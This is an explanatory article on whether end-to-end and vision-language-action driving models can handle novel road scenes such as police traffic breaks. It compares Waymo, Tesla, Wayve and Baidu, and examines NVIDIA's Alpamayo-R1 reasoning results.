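# Can end-to-end AI driving models handle novel road situations?

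## What is a novel road situation, and what is an end-to-end driving model?

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving of a car on public roads. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large numbers of examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. Systems built on these networks carry passengers without a driver in many cities and assist drivers in millions of other cars. It is hard to predict how these systems will behave in a scene unlike any of their examples, and such scenes occur all the time on public roads.

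On California freeways, highway patrol officers use a "traffic break" to hold cars back while someone clears debris or a crash. A patrol car moves to the front of the traffic, turns on its emergency lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one after moving to the state and having no idea what it was, but slowing down and staying behind the police. Potter reported in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to get past one on 6 November 2026.

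Drivers in a traffic break should match the officer's speed, keep their distance and not pass until the emergency lights go off, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *California Driver Handbook*. The shorter *California Quick Reference Drivers Handbook* gives only the reasons for a traffic break, so a newcomer who had studied that edition would still have to work out what to do.

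To match Hogan, a driving system would have to detect the patrol car and its lights, and recognize that the car is weaving across every lane rather than making an ordinary lane change. It would also have to treat the empty road ahead as closed, even without cones or signs. The objects are all familiar, but the situation is difficult because the most similar everyday scenes call for the opposite response. Drivers normally overtake a slow car when the lane beside it is free. When an emergency vehicle is stopped at the roadside with its lights flashing, the California DMV tells drivers to move over and slow down, which in practice means passing it.

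### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers call rare and difficult scenes corner cases and have sorted them in several ways. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks them by how hard they are to detect, from a few faulty pixels to events that unfold over a sequence of images. A coarser division into four kinds is more useful for considering what a car should do.

The simplest kind of novel road situation is an unfamiliar object, such as an animal that appears nowhere in the training recordings. *CODA* (2022), a collection of real road images, defines these as objects that block the car's path or are about to, and that either fall outside the common classes in driving datasets or are unusual examples of one. A truck lying on its side would qualify, even though trucks are common.

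Familiar objects can also appear in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a sofa in a freeway lane, which few drivers have encountered. The catalogue of test scenarios in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) includes an entry for known objects that do not belong on the road. The water and asphalt of a flooded street are likewise ordinary, but the danger lies in the depth, which the California DMV warns may be impossible to judge by looking.

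In other scenes, a person or a temporary sign suspends the ordinary rules. An officer waves cars through a red light, or a flagger at a construction site holds them back from an open lane. The traffic break is another example. Every object is where it might normally be, but what the driver may do has changed. The person's authority also matters. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if it loses sight of that person halfway. Most corner-case schemes are about perception, so these scenes fit them badly.

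In an unfamiliar place, many things differ slightly, including lane markings, the shape of signs and other drivers' habits. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* groups a change of location with changes in weather and time of day because all of them alter the whole image. A new place can matter more than new weather for path planning, since traffic laws may differ there.

Real scenes mix these kinds. For example, a flagger at night in a city where the system has never driven involves at least two.

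### Novel for whom?

All four descriptions leave out which driving system the situation is unfamiliar to. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point to a case where the usual lists go wrong. One published scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, but BMW and Daimler have systems that drive themselves only in traffic jams, so for those systems an empty road would be the unusual scene.

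Their remedy is to define a corner case by the training data. A scene qualifies if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where x is what the sensors record, y is the correct label for it, and P is the probability distribution of the training set. This can come about in two ways. In a semantic corner case, something in the picture has a label that the training set lacks, so P(y) ≈ 0, while the image as a whole looks ordinary. In a covariate corner case the labels are all familiar, so P(y) > 0, but the whole image has shifted, as it does in fog, and P(x) ≈ 0. It follows that novelty can be cured. Once engineers add foggy recordings to the training set, fog stops being a corner case for that model.

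This definition needs two qualifications. No camera image ever recurs exactly, so "near zero" is meaningful only given a measure of how similar two images are, and people can disagree about which measure to use. Also, many differences don't affect how a car should drive, such as another car being painted in a colour absent from the training data. A novel situation is therefore a road scene that differs from the training data in a way that affects what the car should do. A dangerous situation need not be novel. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car. This is risky for any driver, but a good training set may cover it well.

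A scene can therefore be routine for people and novel for a model. Californians who commute by freeway get used to traffic breaks, but a model trained mostly on city streets may have no example of one in its training data. This problem is pressing for large fleets because they regularly meet many kinds of scene that are each very rare, which engineers call the long tail. If a scene occurs once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet it once in eighty years, while a fleet that covers two million miles a week would meet it about twice a week.

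Hogan's first traffic break was also novel in the strict sense, because Hogan had no examples to draw on. Hogan could handle it with just general knowledge of what police do and why. Whether a driving model has anything comparable depends partly on how its makers built and trained it.

### From camera image to planned path

The older design, called a modular system, has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers define what passes between them. In a traffic break, the perception part might turn camera images, often along with range measurements from a laser scanner (lidar), into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a police car forty metres ahead moving slowly left. The prediction part would estimate where each object will be in the next few seconds. The planning part would then compare possible paths and pick one that is legal, smooth and clear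 of the predicted positions.

With this design, an engineer can open the list and find the mistake, or add a rule about police cars that weave. Its weakness is that information can be lost between the parts. If the list has no entry for "is holding traffic back", the planner never receives that fact, however clearly the cameras recorded it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, that errors grow along the chain because each part treats the previous part's output as correct.

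An end-to-end model is a driving system that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Only layers of numbers connect the input to the output, and training adjusts all the layers together according to how good the final path was. Engineers don't have to define a category such as "holding traffic back" in advance. Training can produce that distinction if it helps with the path and occurs in the data often enough. The output is usually a short series of waypoints, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each a position the car should reach at a set time. Some models output steering, throttle and brake values directly.

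The two designs overlap. Hu and colleagues describe a family of end-to-end models that also learn to detect objects and map lanes as steps toward planning a path, so engineers can inspect those intermediate results. Companies' products vary in how closely they follow each design.

Many recent models of either design use transformers, neural networks that split their input into small pieces, such as patches of an image or fragments of words. For each piece, every layer calculates how much weight to give every other piece and mixes in their information using those weights. A patch showing flashing lights can therefore affect how the model treats a patch of empty road on the far side of the image or in a later frame.

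Engineers usually train an end-to-end model by imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes. The model proposes a path for a recorded moment, and the training program measures the gap between that path and the one the human drove, then adjusts the model's numbers to shrink it. Engineers repeat this over a very large number of recordings. Hu and colleagues note that the method is simple and efficient, and that engineers don't have to write a formula for good driving. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, does need such a formula. The model tries actions, normally in simulation, and training strengthens those that score well.

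Imitation training puts little weight on rare scenes because it reduces the average error over all recordings. If traffic breaks make up one recording in a million, a model can get every one of them wrong with almost no effect on that average. By contrast, the data contain many examples of people overtaking slow cars.

Hu and colleagues also list sensitivity to distribution shift as a weakness of the method. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A new city or snow causes it, and the car's own errors can too. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line that human drivers keep, where the recordings offer less guidance, so the next error tends to be larger.

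One proposed answer to rare scenes is to bring in knowledge from outside driving. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text, much of it from the internet, and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM so that it outputs driving actions or a path as well as text. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

a = H(F(x))

Here x is the input (camera images, the car's speed, and perhaps an instruction such as "turn left"). The VLM, F, condenses x into an internal summary, and an added part called the action head, H, converts that summary into an action a. In other designs, the VLM runs slowly in the background and sends guidance to a separate, faster planner.

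According to the survey, broad pretraining should help VLAs in long-tail scenes. This is plausible for the traffic break, because written accounts of police holding up traffic are much easier to find than recordings of it from a car. But a model can describe the scene correctly and still output the wrong path.

### What counts as handling a scene

Whether a car "handled" a traffic break depends on who was responsible for watching the road. The engineering association SAE International set out the standard vocabulary in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A system's level depends on the roles its designers intended for the human and the system, not on how well either performs them. For example, a driver who stops paying attention while cruise control is on still has the role of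 driver.

A supervised system (Level 2) steers, accelerates and brakes, but needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over. A driverless system has no such person. Level 3 lies in between: the user may look away but must take over when the system asks. A UN vehicle-standards body adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also separate systems that need a fallback user from those that do not. They require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported. That requirement could apply to driving on average or to each scene separately, and the two readings would give different results in rare scenes.

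Every system below Level 5, supervised or driverless, also has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as particular roads, weather, speeds and times of day. Limiting the domain excludes some novel situations. For example, a car that stays off freeways will not meet a freeway traffic break. Regulators can add further limits, as California's did with Waymo in November 2026, according to *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026). But all such limits depend on conditions that can be known in advance, such as the type of road, so they cannot rule out unexpected events inside the domain, such as a police officer stepping into a junction.

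One way for a system to succeed in a novel situation within its domain is to drive through correctly, which in a traffic break means slowing down and following the patrol car until its lights go off. Another is to stop safely. When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. Whether stopping is a good choice depends heavily on the location. Stopping behind a police car that is already halting traffic does little harm, but stopping on a railway crossing may be the worst option available.

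The remaining way is to get help in time. In a supervised car, help comes from the driver, who may have a second or two to act. A driverless car can use remote assistance, in which people in an operations centre respond to its queries or suggest a path but do not steer. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) contrasts this with remote driving, in which a distant human takes over the whole driving task. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so on a freeway remote advice mainly helps a car that has already slowed or stopped.

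The distinction matters because a trip can end well even when the system fails, as when a supervised car heads for the gap beside the patrol car and its driver brakes. A driverless car that stops and waits for advice has not interpreted the scene successfully, but stopping is an acceptable response.

To stop or ask for help, the system must first detect that something is wrong. Schmidt and colleagues describe one method, in which software scores how well each image matches the training data and flags those that score below a threshold. This suits fog or a strange animal, but a traffic break on a clear afternoon may well pass the check because the image just shows a police car on a freeway.

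## How much of the driving is one learned model at Waymo, Wayve, Baidu and Tesla?

All four companies now use large neural networks to get from sensor data to a planned path, so they no longer differ in whether they rely on hand-written rules or learned driving. They still differ in the sensors that feed the network, any map it receives, the human-readable intermediate results it produces, and whatever can reject its plan. In a traffic break, these choices determine where a system could detect that the police are holding cars back and where it could lose that information.

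People use "end-to-end" in two ways. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in a 2025 interview that it refers to a way of training, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network can have several distinct parts and still be trained as a whole, as Waymo's is. Tesla and Wayve usually use the term more strictly, to mean a single network with no engineered divisions between the sensors and the driving action.

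### Waymo's three-part network

Waymo's cars use lidar to measure three-dimensional shape, cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar, which works through heavy rain, fog and dust, to track speed, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The cars also use high-definition (HD) maps, which record lanes and other fixed street features in far more detail than a navigation map. Waymo treats the map as one more input, a kind of memory, so the onboard computer can focus its work on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

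Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the network. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines the readings from all three kinds of sensor over time. It produces a list of objects along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then tuned on its own driving data, runs alongside the encoder. Both send their outputs to a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and generates a path for the car. A conference slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also lists text prompts and the vehicle's recent history as inputs, and written rationales among the model's outputs.

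Waymo uses the VLM for scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. Its examples are a burning vehicle on the road ahead and an officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The lanes beside the burning vehicle may be physically clear, so an encoder that only measured free space would find a way through, while the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. But Waymo also reports that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and judge space poorly, so the VLM only supplies "hints" and the faster encoder handles immediate reactions.

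Waymo has not said how long a hint takes to arrive or how much weight the decoder gives it. Both matter at freeway speed.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so engineers use it as a teacher to train a smaller student model to reproduce its behaviour, which is called distillation. Waymo states that the students keep the superior performance of the large models, but gives no figures for rare scenes. Losses seem most likely in those scenes, because a student can match its teacher on nearly every ordinary mile and still differ from it in a traffic break.

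A separate validation layer, itself based on AI, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The layer blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

How well Waymo's validation layer works in an odd scene depends on details the company has not published. A purely physical check would pass a path around a weaving patrol car into an empty lane, because the path is free of collisions and requires no unusual tyre grip. To block it, the layer would need to detect that the police have closed the road. A strict legal check could make the opposite mistake and reject the correct path when an officer waves cars through a red light. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the company's 2025 description lists validation signals among the decoder's outputs. If the layer and the planner rely on the same interpretation of the scene, one error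 in it could get past both.

### EMMA was a research model

In 2024 Waymo published a paper on EMMA, a driving model built on Gemini that is much closer to being a single network. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show its layout. The model takes in camera images, plus text giving a route command such as "turn left" and the car's past motion, and outputs the waypoints the car should follow. It can also output detected objects and the layout of the road, but it doesn't need to produce these first to plan a path.

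EMMA was attractive because it inherited general knowledge from Gemini's training. According to Understanding AI, the paper showed that models of this type handle complicated scenes, such as an officer directing cars around a crash, much better than a traditional modular system. But Waymo's researchers also reported that EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. A model that writes its answer piece by piece can take a long and unpredictable time to finish, and it can overlook objects or report ones that aren't there.

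The deployed system keeps EMMA's idea in its VLM but adds the lidar and radar, the fast encoder and the validation layer, so EMMA's benchmark results are weak evidence of how a Waymo taxi will behave. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single-piece design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Dolgov has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Waymo had built such a system and measured its shortcomings.

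### Tesla's single network

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) as a supervised system and also runs a driverless taxi service. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network in 2024, for city streets early in the year and for highways at the end of September.

Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described the current design at a research workshop in June (*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, 2026). The network takes in camera video, maps and navigation, the car's own motion, sound and optional text prompts, and its final output is the next steering command and the next acceleration. It uses no lidar or radar, and its maps are not HD maps. On a July earnings call, Elluswamy said experts had been wrong to think that lidar, radar and HD maps were essential (Sina Finance, *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, 2026).

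Elluswamy illustrated the severity of this compression with a rough example of seven five-megapixel cameras and thirty seconds of history. Even at one frame a second, that is about a billion pixels. At a realistic frame rate, and after grouping pixels into the units that the network processes, Elluswamy put the input at roughly two billion units, which the network has to reduce to two. The network may learn an accidental connection, such as Elluswamy's example of braking because tree branches are moving. This mistake may go unnoticed as long as moving branches and the real reason for braking tend to appear together.

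Elluswamy argued that a single network need not be opaque, because engineers can train it to produce additional outputs, including vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and a description in words. In one example, the model generates text concluding that cones have blocked the road and that the car needs a new route. If the car had tried to drive around the cones, engineers could have checked whether the model had recognized the closure.

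But Elluswamy did not make clear in the talk which of these outputs run in customers' cars or whether the steering depends on them. He described them both as debugging tools and as reasoning that helps produce the right action. If the steering doesn't depend on an output, the network can correctly label a road "blocked" and still steer into it.

Each car has two main chips with separate power supplies, and each chip holds a copy of the networks. The copies check each other, and either chip can drive if the other fails. This protects well against a broken chip but much less well against a misread scene, because copies with the same training tend to make the same mistake. Elluswamy described no separate layer that tests a proposed action against traffic law or physical limits, though Tesla may have one.

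The newest version, FSD v15, reached its first customers on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes release notes in which Tesla said it had upgraded every part of the network. The network has grown from about one billion to about ten billion parameters, the adjustable values inside it, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). A new vision encoder, which converts camera images into internal numbers, learned from millions of internet videos, and Tesla also uses it in its humanoid robot. Navigation is also becoming a learned component. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) reports that v15 learns from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of trips.

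The training is also not all imitation. The August release notes for the previous version, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), mention an improved reinforcement learning stage.

Drivers with v15 also get a lifelike moving picture of the street on the car's screen. According to Elon Musk, a model with one billion parameters generates this picture as video (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*). The picture is therefore not a direct view into the driving network, and an accurate picture of a patrol car is weak evidence that the network interpreted the patrol car correctly.

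### Wayve's map-free model

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, sells driving software to carmakers and is preparing robotaxi trials with Uber. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interviewer described Wayve's design as one enormous neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed that this was true "at a very simple level".

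Wayve's software doesn't use HD maps, and *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* gives this as the reason it can expand easily to new places. A company that relies on detailed maps must survey each city and keep the survey up to date. Wayve's network instead infers the lanes from live sensor data, so it has no stored map to consult when snow covers the markings or a lorry hides a sign.

Wayve has no fixed set of sensors. Slides by Fabris for the company describe the software as independent of sensors and chips, so a carmaker can choose its own. The inputs may therefore differ between Wayve cars, and a result from one model of car may not carry over to another.

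Kendall also conceded that more data alone will not eliminate hallucinations, and that the architecture has to be "functionally safe" while remaining end-to-end. In cars, functional safety means that a fault in the electronics or software does not lead to unreasonable danger. Wayve has disclosed little about how it achieves this. A company diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it. In 2024 Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that could take in additional kinds of sensor data. Understanding AI noticed that it resembles Waymo's fast encoder, but did not claim that the two are the same. By February 2026 Wayve was advertising a "safety-by-design architecture" in a press release. If a separate subsystem can change or stop the main model's plan, Wayve's product is also a hybrid to some degree.

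In April 2024 Wayve introduced LINGO-2, a model that combines vision, language and action to explain the driving and help determine it. Wood (2024), in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*, called it the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. LINGO-2 shows that Wayve can connect words to driving, but it does not establish that the software in a customer's car reasons in words, or that such a model's explanations give the real cause of what the car did.

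### Baidu's foundation model and its supports

Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, mainly in China. It announced its Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM) in May 2024 and put it into its sixth-generation robotaxis (Zhang, 2024, *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving*). That vehicle, the RT6, has over 40 sensors, according to Pan's slides for the company.

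The public description of Baidu's model is short. Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot* lists cameras and lidar for perception, recordings of human driving as the source of natural and safe paths, and a VLM for understanding city scenes. Baidu says the VLM is meant to reduce detours and ease congestion, a more modest task than the one Waymo gives Gemini. In November 2026 Baidu presented Apollo World, a simulated world that feeds artificial camera and lidar data to the driving software. Lucia (2026) reported in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that, according to a Baidu engineer, combining camera and lidar data gives the system more information than vision alone.

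It is unclear whether ADFM is one network or several. When Baidu released version 10.0 of its open platform for outside developers, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International described ADFM as an improvement to the platform's core modules and still listed perception, localization, and planning and control separately. Baidu's robotaxis may differ from this developers' edition. Liang Wang, chief architect of Baidu's driving group, has since spoken of deploying end-to-end models at scale, so the company may be moving away from separate modules.

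Baidu's product page does not describe a map, but it lists backup systems for high-precision localization, which often works by matching sensor readings to a stored detailed map.

Baidu bases the case for its design on redundancy. Its cars have backups for perception, computing, steering, braking, power and the network connection, and a six-level strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition. These keep the car controllable when a part breaks, but in a traffic break every part works and the car still has to interpret what the police are doing. Wang acknowledged a related problem, that end-to-end models are less predictable. To address this, Baidu tests them in Apollo World before release, which should also reduce the road testing each new version needs. That testing averages more than 700,000 kilometres. Baidu's public description doesn't mention an equivalent of Waymo's check on every path,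 though Baidu may well have one.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Of the four companies, only Tesla relies on cameras alone as a matter of principle. On the July earnings call, Elluswamy said that Tesla's taxis had driven over 380,000 miles without supervision or a major accident, and presented this as proof that lidar, radar and HD maps are unnecessary. Waymo has concluded from more than 200 million driverless miles, over 500 times as many, that safe driverless service at scale needs cameras, lidar and radar.

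Neither Waymo's nor Tesla's driving record isolates the effect of the sensors, because the fleets also differ in software, maps, cities and operating rules. Tesla's miles show that cars with only cameras can complete driverless trips, which some engineers used to doubt, but not how often such cars would fail in scenes that occur once in several million miles. Waymo's miles show that its system works well on average, but not that every part of it is necessary. A fair test would train the same network with and without lidar and run both versions through the same rare scenes. Waymo's posts and Elluswamy's talk report no such comparison.

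The additional sensors have a clear advantage in some novel situations. Lidar measures the distance to an object whether or not the network was trained on similar objects, so it detects a sofa in the lane as something solid even if the sofa fits no category. A camera system has to infer distance from the image. It can learn to do this, and Elluswamy showed detailed three-dimensional reconstructions that Tesla's software had made from camera video alone. But the inference still depends on training and is harder to trust in fog or darkness. Tesla's August release notes list rare and low-visibility scenes among the improvements.

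Lidar helps much less with the traffic break or the officer at the red light. The patrol car's position was already clear. The self-driving car has to recognize that an officer is using the patrol car to close the road, which a more exact distance measurement does not show.

### What a readable interface keeps and loses

Elluswamy objects mainly to the boundaries between the parts of a modular system. Perception, prediction and planning depend closely on each other, so information should flow freely until the final decision. Engineers also find it very hard to write down what people want, and no one can list all the trade-offs in advance. One of Elluswamy's examples is a large puddle in the road. A rule against entering the oncoming lane is sensible, but going round the puddle is better than driving through it when the view is clear and nobody is coming.

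Another of Elluswamy's clips shows what a narrow interface might leave out. A car ahead loses its grip on a slippery road and begins to spin towards the barrier, away from the Tesla's path. A planner that received only positions and short-term predictions could conclude that the way was clear, but the Tesla begins slowing before the crash. This is one clip that Tesla selected, so it doesn't show how often the network gets such scenes right, but it illustrates a reaction that would be difficult to write as a rule.

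Waymo accepts much of this criticism. Its engineers once had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, an arrangement the company now describes as impossible to maintain at scale. Dolgov said you cannot simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so Waymo's encoder passes embeddings to the decoder along with the list of objects. Understanding AI suspects that the method resembles one in a 2024 Waymo paper, in which the network learns what to record about each object. For a pedestrian, that might include head and arm positions.

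Waymo keeps the readable list so that engineers can check it against what was in a scene. The list also gives the validation layer definite information to use while the car is driving. But information that doesn't fit on the list may reach Waymo's planner through the embeddings without reaching the validation layer, which would make the check weakest in scenes that engineers had no category for.

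A single network avoids the bottleneck, but Motional, another developer of driverless cars, says large neural networks are not easy to inspect, which is why people call them black boxes. Tesla's additional outputs help engineers trace a failure afterwards. They can prevent one only if a system in the car checks them as it drives and can act on a contradiction, for instance when the road is closed according to the text output but the car is steering into it.

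Understanding AI concluded in December 2025 that the differences between Waymo and its rivals are smaller than either side admits. Waymo could remove its sensor fusion encoder if it stopped being useful, and its model would then be much like theirs. Tesla and Wayve have a commercial reason to play down whatever structure their systems contain, because investors like the story of one simple model that improves with scale. The conclusion seems right about the networks but is less convincing about the complete cars, since lidar, a detailed map and a veto over every path are substantial differences even if the networks become similar.

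### What an outsider can infer from a failure

Several faults could explain why the Waymo taxi tried to pass the police on 6 November 2026, and a roadside video can't show which occurred. The encoder may have missed the weaving. The VLM may have failed to recognize a traffic break, or its hint may have come too late or had too little effect on the decoder. The student model in the car may have lost an ability its teacher model had. Whatever the cause, the validation layer either failed to catch a bad path or found nothing wrong because the path met all its checks.

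The incident is evidence against Waymo's system as a whole, but does not by itself show what a pure end-to-end model would have done. Such a model might have followed the patrol car, because it would have decided directly from the images without first making a list of objects. It might also have passed the police sooner, because there would have been no second layer to block the decision. Successes are also hard to attribute. When a Waymo car handles a strange junction well, the reason may be the learned model, the HD map or the validation layer. When a Tesla does so under supervision, the driver may have helped.

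Companies could tell these explanations apart by replaying the scene in simulation with one part switched off. Outsiders have to rely on what the company releases, and they need to know which software was running, which can be hard to establish. In July, Tesla's taxis already had an early version of v15 with about 40 per cent of the planned improvements, while Tesla was still sending its customers updates to v14 in August. A taxi ride and a customer's video from the same summer week could therefore show two different networks. The taxis and customers' cars now run the same software, according to IT之家.

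## Does reasoning in language help a car with a scene it has never met?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are based on the hypothesis that knowledge from the web will help a car in scenes that driving recordings rarely show, such as a flooded street or an officer waving cars through a red light. Many of these models now generate a short written explanation, called a reasoning trace, before they output a path.

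For the hypothesis to hold in a traffic break, the model has a fraction of a second to connect the weaving patrol car with something it learned from the web and use that to plan a path that stays behind the car. There is fairly good evidence that training with language improves driving in difficult scenes, but much weaker evidence that the written reasoning itself causes the improvement.

### From pixels to a path in Alpamayo-R1

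The chip company NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Alpamayo driving models, so outside researchers can run and test them. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these reasoning models. The model takes two seconds of video, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction. Most of the experiments used two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto.

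A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. In the paper's example, a 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A car with six to ten cameras would produce thousands of tokens at every time step, too many for a quick response, so NVIDIA also tested encoders that compress several cameras and frames together. One used a twentieth as many tokens per image without making the planned paths less accurate.

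The tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had tuned on questions about the physical world, including driving. It generates the reasoning trace, for example, that the car is moving right within its lane to avoid construction barriers.

A smaller network, the path decoder, then produces the plan. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and corrects them over five or ten steps:

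aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ · v(aₜ, o, Reason)

Here a is the full list of accelerations and curvatures, t runs from 0 (random values) to 1 (the finished plan), and δ is the step size. In training, the network learns to compute the correction v from the observations o (the images and the car's motion) and the reasoning trace. Standard equations of motion turn the finished list into positions on the road.

The decoder receives the images directly, so it can plan a path from them and ignore the reasoning text. Whether it uses that text depends on training.

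### Three stages of training

The model first learned to output paths from 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities. It then learned to explain them from 700,000 video segments with written explanations. Each explanation could include at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of fifteen, and could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. NVIDIA adopted these rules because explanations in earlier datasets were often vague, cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or referred to events that had not happened yet. Large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and NVIDIA planned to have people check about a tenth.

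The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model generates several explanations and paths for one scene, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. A separate reasoning model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program gives one point if the path matches the manoeuvre in the text and none if it doesn't. Further rewards favour paths that are smooth, close to the human driver's and free of collisions. NVIDIA tried these rewards in combination on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters:

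| Rewards used | Average path error | Explanation grade | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this stage) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Explanation only | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Explanation and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Explanation, match and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only a model's explanations in training, the explanations improved a great deal, but the model's planned paths moved slightly further from the human driver's and matched the explanations less often. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence of a good plan unless training links the two.

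The matching program may also cause trouble in novel scenes. It gives no points when it can't match an explanation to a decision on its fixed list. The list covers the right response to a traffic break, which is to follow the vehicle ahead. But if a scene called for a response that wasn't on the list, this reward would push the model away from it.

### How much did reasoning improve the driving?

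To measure the benefit of reasoning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same recordings to output only a path. They tested both models on drives from regions they had kept out of training. In an open-loop test on difficult scenes, the average error over six seconds was 0.868 metres with reasoning and 0.994 metres without it, which they report as a 12 per cent improvement. On more ordinary scenes the gain was about 5 per cent. The measure is lenient because each model proposes six paths and is scored only on the one closest to the human's, whereas a real car has to pick one.

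A third model output short action labels such as "steer left" before the path, but gave no reasons for them. Its error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres, so about half the benefit came from naming the action and the rest from explaining it.

NVIDIA also ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets, using 75 demanding scenarios of twenty seconds each. The car left the road in 17 per cent of scenarios without reasoning and 11 per cent with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but that is a difference of about one scenario, well within the margin of error. The average distance between events that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.86 kilometres without reasoning and 0.87 with it. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car.

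In January 2026 Wang and colleagues revised the paper's abstract, which now gives a 35 per cent reduction in close encounters. The original abstract gave a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters and a 35 per cent reduction in leaving the road. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test car through city streets and reported no human interventions, but did not give the mileage.

None of these tests shows how the model handles a scene it has never met. "Difficult" meant rare or demanding, not necessarily new to the model, and the fine-tuning data included a category for driving around construction objects. Outsiders can't easily check what else that data contained. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the first Alpamayo's weights but not its training data or recipe.

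KE:SAI also released a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the first Alpamayo, and reported that it beat both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The model can be trained in under a day on a single eight-processor machine. Good driving in simulation evidently doesn't require a large language model. The case for language has to rest on scenes where the car must understand what is happening, and an average score can hide how well a model handles them.

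### Reasoning takes time

On a powerful graphics processor, NVIDIA's model produced a path in 29 milliseconds without reasoning and 99 milliseconds with it, because generating a 40-token reasoning trace took 70 milliseconds. The total is just under the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit for real-time driving. A car at 65 miles per hour travels almost three metres in that time. A trace ten times as long would add more than half a second, during which the car would travel another 18 metres. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also concludes that long written reasoning is too slow for driving.

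Wang and colleagues suggest that later models could reason only when a scene is dangerous or ambiguous. This would save time on ordinary roads, but the car would first have to recognize that a scene is ambiguous.

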